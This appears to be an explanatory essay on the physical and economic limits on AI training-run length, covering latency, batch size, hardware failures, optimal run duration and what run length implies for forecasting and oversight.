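| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The H100 is newer than the A100 but has a lower threshold, because NVIDIA increased its arithmetic speed more than its memory and network bandwidth. A faster chip finishes its share of the arithmetic sooner, which leaves less time for communication to overlap with it. When the paper appeared in 2024, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1/400 of the H100's threshold.

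Developers could still complete a run beyond the threshold by accepting lower utilization and buying more chips. But in the model, no number of chips could finish a run larger than about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the "latency wall".

### Where the latency wall comes from

The calculation of the latency wall is simple enough to do by hand, and Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* sets it out. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so the number of steps is 20N divided by the batch size. In every step, the chips have to work through the layers in order, forward and then backward, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way. If each multiplication and the exchange after it take at least a certain delay, then

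shortest step = 4 × layers × delay

shortest run = 20N / batch size × 4 × layers × delay

Epoch AI uses a delay of 9 microseconds. About half of this is the shortest time that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured for any matrix multiplication on an A100, and the rest allows for network delay. With 120 layers, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is enough time for 1.8 billion such steps, which would process about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 4 million tokens per step. By the 20-token rule, that is enough to train a model with about 360 trillion parameters (Epoch AI rounds this to 400 trillion). Training it would take roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token.

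Developers would probably run out of money first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run a twentieth as large, at 10³⁰ FLOP, would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

Current steps are far longer than this minimum of 4.3 milliseconds. Azure's took nearly 300 times as long, and ByteDance's roughly 2,000 to 4,400 times as long. Latency hardly matters in such runs because each chip has a lot of arithmetic to do between messages. For example, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical large matrix multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B took about a millisecond on one GPU.

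### The shortest run for a fixed amount of compute

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fixed the length of the run and looked for the largest amount of compute it could use. The same formulas can also give the shortest possible run for a fixed amount of compute, which is the question raised by the argument about training hours.

By the 20-token rule, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with about 645 billion parameters on 12.9 trillion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, this takes 3.2 million steps. If the model has 120 layers and each step takes the minimum of 4.3 milliseconds, the run lasts 3.9 hours. This is the serial floor for that method, under the model's assumptions. Finishing in that time would take 3.6 million H100s even if every chip ran at its peak speed, and at the floor the chips would be idle much of the time.

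A developer who wanted to keep utilization high would have to stop adding chips sooner. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available. A run with 1/400 of the compute could therefore finish efficiently in 1/20 of three months, or 4.5 days. The first two rows of the table assume 40% utilization.

| Length of run | H100s | Position |
|---|---|---|
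| 90 days | 16,000 | Well within the efficient range |
| 4.5 days | 325,000 | Near the end of the efficient range |
| 3.9 hours | Over 3.6 million | Serial floor |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simple formulas could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in compute. Because compute scales with the square of training time in these formulas, the error in time would be a factor of about 3 to 10, so the shortest efficient run might take anywhere from half a day to a month and a half. On the central estimate, a developer could shorten the run 20-fold with almost the same number of chip-hours. This supports the premise that training time could be reduced greatly, but no one has tested the calculation with 325,000 chips on a run of this size.

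The minimum training time also rises with the size of the run. At the same batch size and depth, a hundred times the compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, so the shortest possible run would take 39 hours instead of 3.9.

### Larger batches and shallower models

If larger batches reduce the number of steps proportionally, they reduce the minimum training time by the same proportion. Developers already use batches of more than 4 million tokens. Meta increased Llama 3's batch size to 16 million tokens during training, and Lyu and colleagues note that the Chinese company MiniMax increased MiniMax-01's from 16 million to 128 million. With batches of 16 million tokens, the 3.9 hours in the example would fall to about one hour.

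Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 26 million tokens for the 12.9 trillion tokens in the example. That would lower the floor to 36 minutes, or 43 minutes with the 20% more steps that their definition allows. Epoch AI finds that using this formula in the model also raises the H100's efficiency threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper rule, which DeepSeek published in 2024, raises it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. The largest uncertainty in their results is therefore how quickly useful batch sizes grow with scale.

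A model with half as many layers would have half the minimum step time. To keep the same number of parameters, developers would have to make each layer wider, which would also give tensor parallelism larger matrices to split. But how much performance a wide, shallow model loses is uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred their rule for depth from the models in the Chinchilla study, which did not test whether those depths were best. If depth could stay roughly constant while batches grew as expected, Epoch AI calculates that the latency wall would move by many orders of magnitude, though it considers larger batches a more plausible way past the wall.

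### Newer hardware

Better hardware helps most when bandwidth and latency improve together. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, cutting all latencies tenfold raises the H100's threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to only 10²⁹ FLOP. Connecting every GPU at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10²⁹, and making both changes raises it to 5 × 10³¹.

Hardware since 2024 has mainly improved bandwidth. NVLink connected 8 GPUs in the H100 servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied, and now connects 72 in systems like Azure's, at twice the speed per GPU. Azure's connections between racks are also twice as fast as the H100's standard network. But the new GPUs do arithmetic more than twice as fast, so they need the extra bandwidth just to keep the old balance between computation and communication. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found that communication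 became more of a bottleneck with newer generations of hardware.

The evidence on latency is mixed. *Inter-GPU Latency on B200 Higher Than on Hopper*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports that eight B200 GPUs took about 3 microseconds at best to combine a tiny amount of data, while eight of the older H200s took 2.3. These are one user's measurements on single servers. NVIDIA reports that new software cuts the latency of small messages by up to a factor of nine, but only among GPUs connected by NVLink, at most 72 of them.

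The larger NVLink groups may have raised the efficiency threshold somewhat. The latency wall has probably moved less, since a run near that limit would have to send messages among far more than 72 GPUs. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still repeats the original figures of 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### When chips fail

The model's least realistic assumption is that chips never fail. In synchronous training, one broken GPU can stop all the others, and the job then has to restart from its last checkpoint. Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. Maintenance and other planned changes caused 47. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Of these, faulty GPUs caused 148 and errors in GPU memory caused 72.

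Training still made progress more than 90% of the time, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. A GPU that was slow but hadn't failed could also delay the run, because thousands of others might have to wait for it. Midday heat also changed the GPUs' clock speeds, which made throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day.

More chips mean more frequent failures. In Meta's log, unexpected interruptions averaged one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have one every 30 minutes and a million GPUs one every 3 minutes. Reliability varies between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta, or only about 8,000 GPU-hours per failure.

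Restarting also takes longer on a large cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. A similar job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of the time training. If nothing else changed, tripling the GPUs from 32,000 to 100,000 would make a run only about 1.4 times faster.

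Salpekar and colleagues reduced this loss by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue with a smaller batch. This cut the delay per failure to 3 minutes and raised the useful share of time to 80%, so the larger cluster would be about 2.6 times as fast as the smaller one. The varying batch size changes the training slightly, but tests on 256 GPUs suggested that this does not noticeably affect the finished model.

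Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that failures put no practical limit on the size of training runs. Its calculation concerns how often to save checkpoints:

share of time lost = time to save / interval between saves + interval between saves / (2 × time between failures)

The second term accounts for the work lost in a failure, which is half an interval's worth on average. With Llama 3's failure rate and 2.5 seconds to save, the best interval is about 4 minutes and the loss is 2.1%. Epoch AI estimates that if GPUs kept copies of their data in one another's memory, saving would be fast enough for hundreds of millions of GPUs. But the formula leaves out the time to restart, which was the main problem in Meta's larger cluster. Epoch AI expects spare machines and faster recovery to solve that problem, but says this would take significant engineering work.

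At Llama 3's failure rate, the 325,000 GPUs in the 4.5-day example would have a failure about every 9 minutes. If restarting took 10 minutes, the run would hardly progress. With a 3-minute delay after each failure, it would train for about two-thirds of the time and finish in a little under 7 days.

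## Why large runs last months, and when hours still matter

By the estimates above, 325,000 H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week. Two smaller runs with published records took two to three months. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The last column of the table divides each run's chip-hours by the 168 hours in a week to give the number of chips that would finish the run in a week if adding chips lost no efficiency.

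| Model | Chips | Chip-hours | Duration | Chips for one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 16,384 H100 | 30.84 million | 78–90 days | 184,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 2.79 million | 57 days | 16,600 |

The chip-hours for Llama come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and those for DeepSeek come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Llama's run would have taken 78 days if all 16,384 GPUs had worked throughout, but Meta used only 8,192 for part of it. Epoch AI, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, says the run took up to 90 days.

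According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama or slightly better. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours to train but only about one and a half times as many days, because Meta had eight times as many chips. Comparing only the durations would therefore miss nearly all of the difference in efficiency.

### Llama in a week

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. Even if Meta had used all of them with no loss of efficiency, training Llama would have taken 52 days.

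If Meta had owned 184,000 GPUs, each of the 1.2 million steps in its learning-rate schedule would have had to take half a second on average, compared with more than five seconds in the actual run. Network latency would not have prevented this, because at the minimum of about 4 milliseconds per step calculated above, 1.2 million steps take less than an hour and a half.

The batch size would have been a bigger problem. Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs, in 16 pipeline stages of 8 GPUs each. A batch of 16 million tokens held 2,048 sequences, so with 128 copies, each processed 16 sequences per step. With 184,000 GPUs, there would be about 1,430 copies and only 1.4 sequences for each. Because so few sequences would pass through each pipeline, the ratio of idle time to working time would be about 11 times as high. For the first fifth or so of the data, Meta used batches of 8 million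 tokens or less, which held at most 1,024 sequences, so hundreds of copies would have had no sequences to process.

Meta could have divided the model differently or used larger batches. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens, with the batch raised to 134 million tokens partway through. A batch that large would give each of the 1,430 copies about 11 sequences. But the Arcee team used the Muon optimizer, partly because it tolerates larger batches, while Meta used AdamW, so copying the recipe would have meant changing Meta's training method.

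Failures would have added to the delay. At the rate Meta recorded, 184,000 GPUs would have an unexpected interruption every 16 minutes. A week's training would take about 8.6 days if each interruption caused a 3-minute delay, and about 18 days if each restart took 10 minutes.

Training DeepSeek-V3 in one week looks much more practical. It would need about as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama, and companies have already run the MLPerf version of the model on 8,192 newer GPUs.

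### What else the chips could do

With perfect scaling, DeepSeek could have used 4,096 GPUs for 28 days instead of 2,048 for 57. Either run would cost about $5.6 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes. A company that rents chips would have no reason to choose the longer run if it could rent the extra chips at the same price.

Advanced chips may not be available. The United States restricts their export to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

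Even developers with plenty of chips have other uses for them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models made up about 10% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI had used all its R&D chips for its final runs, one run after another, the runs would have taken about five weeks in total.

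If scaling were perfect, it would be better to run jobs one after another on the whole cluster than side by side. Suppose two jobs each need the whole cluster for ten days. If they run side by side on half the chips each, both finish on day 20. If they run one after the other, the first finishes on day 10 and the second still finishes on day 20. Developers who run many jobs at once may do so to avoid the inefficiency of very large runs, because their researchers need results from small experiments every day, or because their chips are in different places.

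On a shared machine, other people's jobs affect the length of a run. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates 215 days of training for its 40-billion-parameter model, the largest in a family of Spanish language models. That is more than twice as long as Llama's run, for a model a tenth the size. The team started on a new cluster with faulty parts, and after the cluster opened to other users, each restarted job had to wait in a queue.

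### Why runs have become longer

Training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5 and covers 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when it was released. For notable AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI finds that training runs have become 1.2 times as long each year since 2010.

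Runs became longer even though clusters became much larger, because developers used both the extra chips and the extra time to train with more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. If longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4 per year, then more chips, faster chips and changes in utilization contributed the remaining factor of about 3.6.

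If the trend continued, a company that trained for 90 days in 2024 would have trained for about six months in 2026. This is hard to check because developers often keep the length of their runs private. The LessWrong post collected records of 746 training runs but could use only 95, mainly because the others did not include a duration. Published figures from 2026 tend to come from much smaller projects, such as the 3-billion-parameter model that Minder and colleagues trained in 40 hours on 160 GPUs.

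### The longest run worth doing

A developer that plans to release a model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. Let S be the starting date and T the release date. If the useful computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a fixed budget gives

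useful compute by the release date = c × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

where c is a constant. The exponential is the benefit of waiting, and T − S is the time left for training. Differentiating with respect to S and setting the result to zero gives

g × (T − S) − 1 = 0

so the best length is T − S = 1/g. If a run is longer than that, the developer would gain more from better technology by starting a day later than it would lose in training time.

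Epoch AI's later estimate assumes that each year chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar and algorithms need a third as much compute for the same result. Together, these gains multiply effective compute per dollar by 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 a year, which is a continuous growth rate of ln(4.05), or 1.40. The best run length is the inverse of that rate, 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend in run lengths continues, the largest runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

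The formula also shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length.

| Length of run | Useful compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Training runs of six months to a year are nearly as good as the optimum. A three-month run gets two-thirds of the maximum with about a third of the training time, because it starts later and uses better technology.

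Faster progress shortens the best length for a training run. *Trends in AI* gives a newer figure for growth in chip performance per dollar, 1.49 times a year, which lowers the best length to 8.0 months. Algorithmic progress has a larger effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve, ranging from 6 to 8 months. Halving every 6 months is a fourfold improvement each year, and with the newer chip figure it gives a best length of 6.7 months.

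### How far to trust the estimate

The simple formula assumes that the developer has a fixed deadline and budget, buys all its chips at the start and does not change the algorithm during the run. It also assumes that technology improves smoothly and that any number of chips can share the work efficiently.

Sevilla and colleagues also considered budgets that grow each year, which give developers another reason to wait before starting a run. With their 2022 growth rates, this cut the best run length from 1.2 years to 6.5 months. If developers could add new chips during a run, they wouldn't have to wait for a larger budget, and the best length was 10.2 months. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate because it thinks developers can add chips mid-run, with some engineering effort.

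If a developer can instead rent any number of chips for any length of time, it does best to wait until just before the deadline and then train very quickly on a huge number of them. The length of the run then depends on how well training can be parallelized and how many chips are available to rent. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about bought chips. A company that buys them shortly before a deadline can use them for its next project, so the purchase is less wasteful than the formula implies.

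The post also tested whether developers behave as the formula predicts, and they mostly don't seem to. The average run used a type of GPU that had been on the market for two and a half years. Members of EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, told the researchers that future hardware and algorithms were too hard to predict for this kind of planning. The longest run in the data took six months, which fits most versions of the estimate but also many other theories.

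Commenting on the post, Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from training longer against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold while technology keeps improving this fast. That seems reasonable for the largest runs, because a company that trained for two years would probably lose to one that started a year later, whether or not either had done the calculation.

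### When hours predict how soon a gain arrives

A critic of the argument against training hours can accept all of this and still say that hours matter to people who want to know how soon an AI system could gain some dangerous ability. The hours would change with the number of chips, but that number is limited. If the necessary run takes six months on the largest cluster that exists, these people have about six months from the day it starts.

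When a run takes much longer than the minimum set by its sequential steps, its length depends on how many chip-hours it needs and how many chips are available. The hours a past run took are therefore a good guide to a future run only if both have about the same number of chips relative to the work.

Small runs usually don't meet this condition. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's original two-week run would take less than two hours on Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its successor, Colossus 2, is the largest known AI data center in November 2026, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. A one-week run would need 16,600 GPUs for DeepSeek-V3, about 1% of that capacity, and 184,000 for Llama, about 12%. A forecaster who expected another developer to need 57 days because DeepSeek did could be wrong by a factor of eight.

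However, spare chips do not always help a small run. *HoloMotion-1.5* (2026) describes training a program that makes humanoid robots imitate human movements. In one experiment, each run used 16 GPU-hours, either 16 hours on one GPU or less time on more GPUs with proportionally larger batches. The run on 16 GPUs took an hour and collected 79% as much experience as the single-GPU run, but it made only 4% as many updates to the program. The single-GPU run gave the best result. With more GPU-hours, the 16-GPU run might have caught up, but it would then have used more computing time in total and been less than 16 times faster.

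The largest runs are different because there are few spare chips. A run that used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days would take 3.2 billion H100-hours, about 105 times as many as Llama's. Finishing it in a week would require the equivalent of 19 million H100s. Meta's planned Hyperion data center, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, would still need more than a month. Epoch AI estimates that data centers this large take about two years to build, so a developer would have the model much sooner by starting on the hardware it already has.

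A company might also have to share Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, lists three users: SpaceXAI (which owns the chips), Anthropic and the software company Cursor. If one of them had a third of the capacity, the 90-day run would take 270 days, slightly longer than the 8.6-month optimum. That company could finish sooner by combining chips at several sites, though slower connections between sites would reduce efficiency.

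For a run like this, the hours needed on existing hardware are a useful forecast, though they can be too high if more chips arrive during the run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 278,000 H100s in October 2025, 556,000 by April 2026 and 1.1 million by mid-June. A run that started in October and needed nine months on the original chips would have finished in a little over seven months if it had also used the chips added by April.

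The forecast also depends on knowing how much work the run needs, which a developer doesn't know precisely for an ability no system has yet. The final run may also come after a long period of experiments. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that those experiments usually use more compute than the final run.

Hours also matter to people who supervise AI development. The LessWrong post notes that a longer run gives researchers more time to inspect a model during training, and that inspectors who visit data centers periodically could miss a short one. Inspectors who visit every 30 days would see a 78-day run at least twice, but would have less than a one-in-four chance of arriving during a seven-day run. Elapsed time is the right measure here, and the number of chips matters because it affects how long inspectors have.

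### Investment and the human range in Go

Forecasters sometimes treat Go as a precedent for how quickly AI could advance from average human ability to the best human level. Go programs spent decades below professional strength, then passed every human within two years. If other abilities followed the same pattern, people would have little time between the first AI that could compete with an average person and one far better than anyone.

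Investment may explain much of that speed. Before DeepMind took up the game, developers had put relatively little money and hardware into Go. When a large company suddenly multiplies the effort, it isn't surprising for progress that might have taken many years to take one or two.

How long the crossing took also depends on how the human range is defined, because most of the casual players at its lower end have never trained seriously. If everyone trained extensively, the best might be about ten stones ahead of the weakest, at a rough guess. A stone measures Go strength by the number of extra stones a weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's adds about one stone, which is also a rough guess. On these guesses, crossing the range takes ten doublings, or a network about 1,000 times as large.

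A developer that starts with a small budget can increase its resources 1,000-fold in a single project, but one that already uses the largest data center cannot. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the capital cost of Colossus 2 is about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, so 1,000 times its November capacity would cost around $48 trillion. At the recent growth rate of 5 times a year, training compute takes 4.3 years to grow 1,000-fold. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, an equivalent gain from compute and algorithms together takes about 2.5 years.

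Investment will probably already be high when AI approaches the general ability of an average person, so a sudden thousandfold increase would be much harder than it was in Go. This is a reason to expect AI to cross the range of human ability more slowly, though the numbers from Go may not apply to other abilities.

A smaller jump would still be possible. A company that spends a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs could put nearly all of its R&D compute into one run, for a one-time increase of up to tenfold. In the Go example, that is worth a little over three stones. A better method could add more without new chips. If a fiftyfold saving like KataGo's went entirely into a larger network, it would be worth between five and six stones by the same rule.
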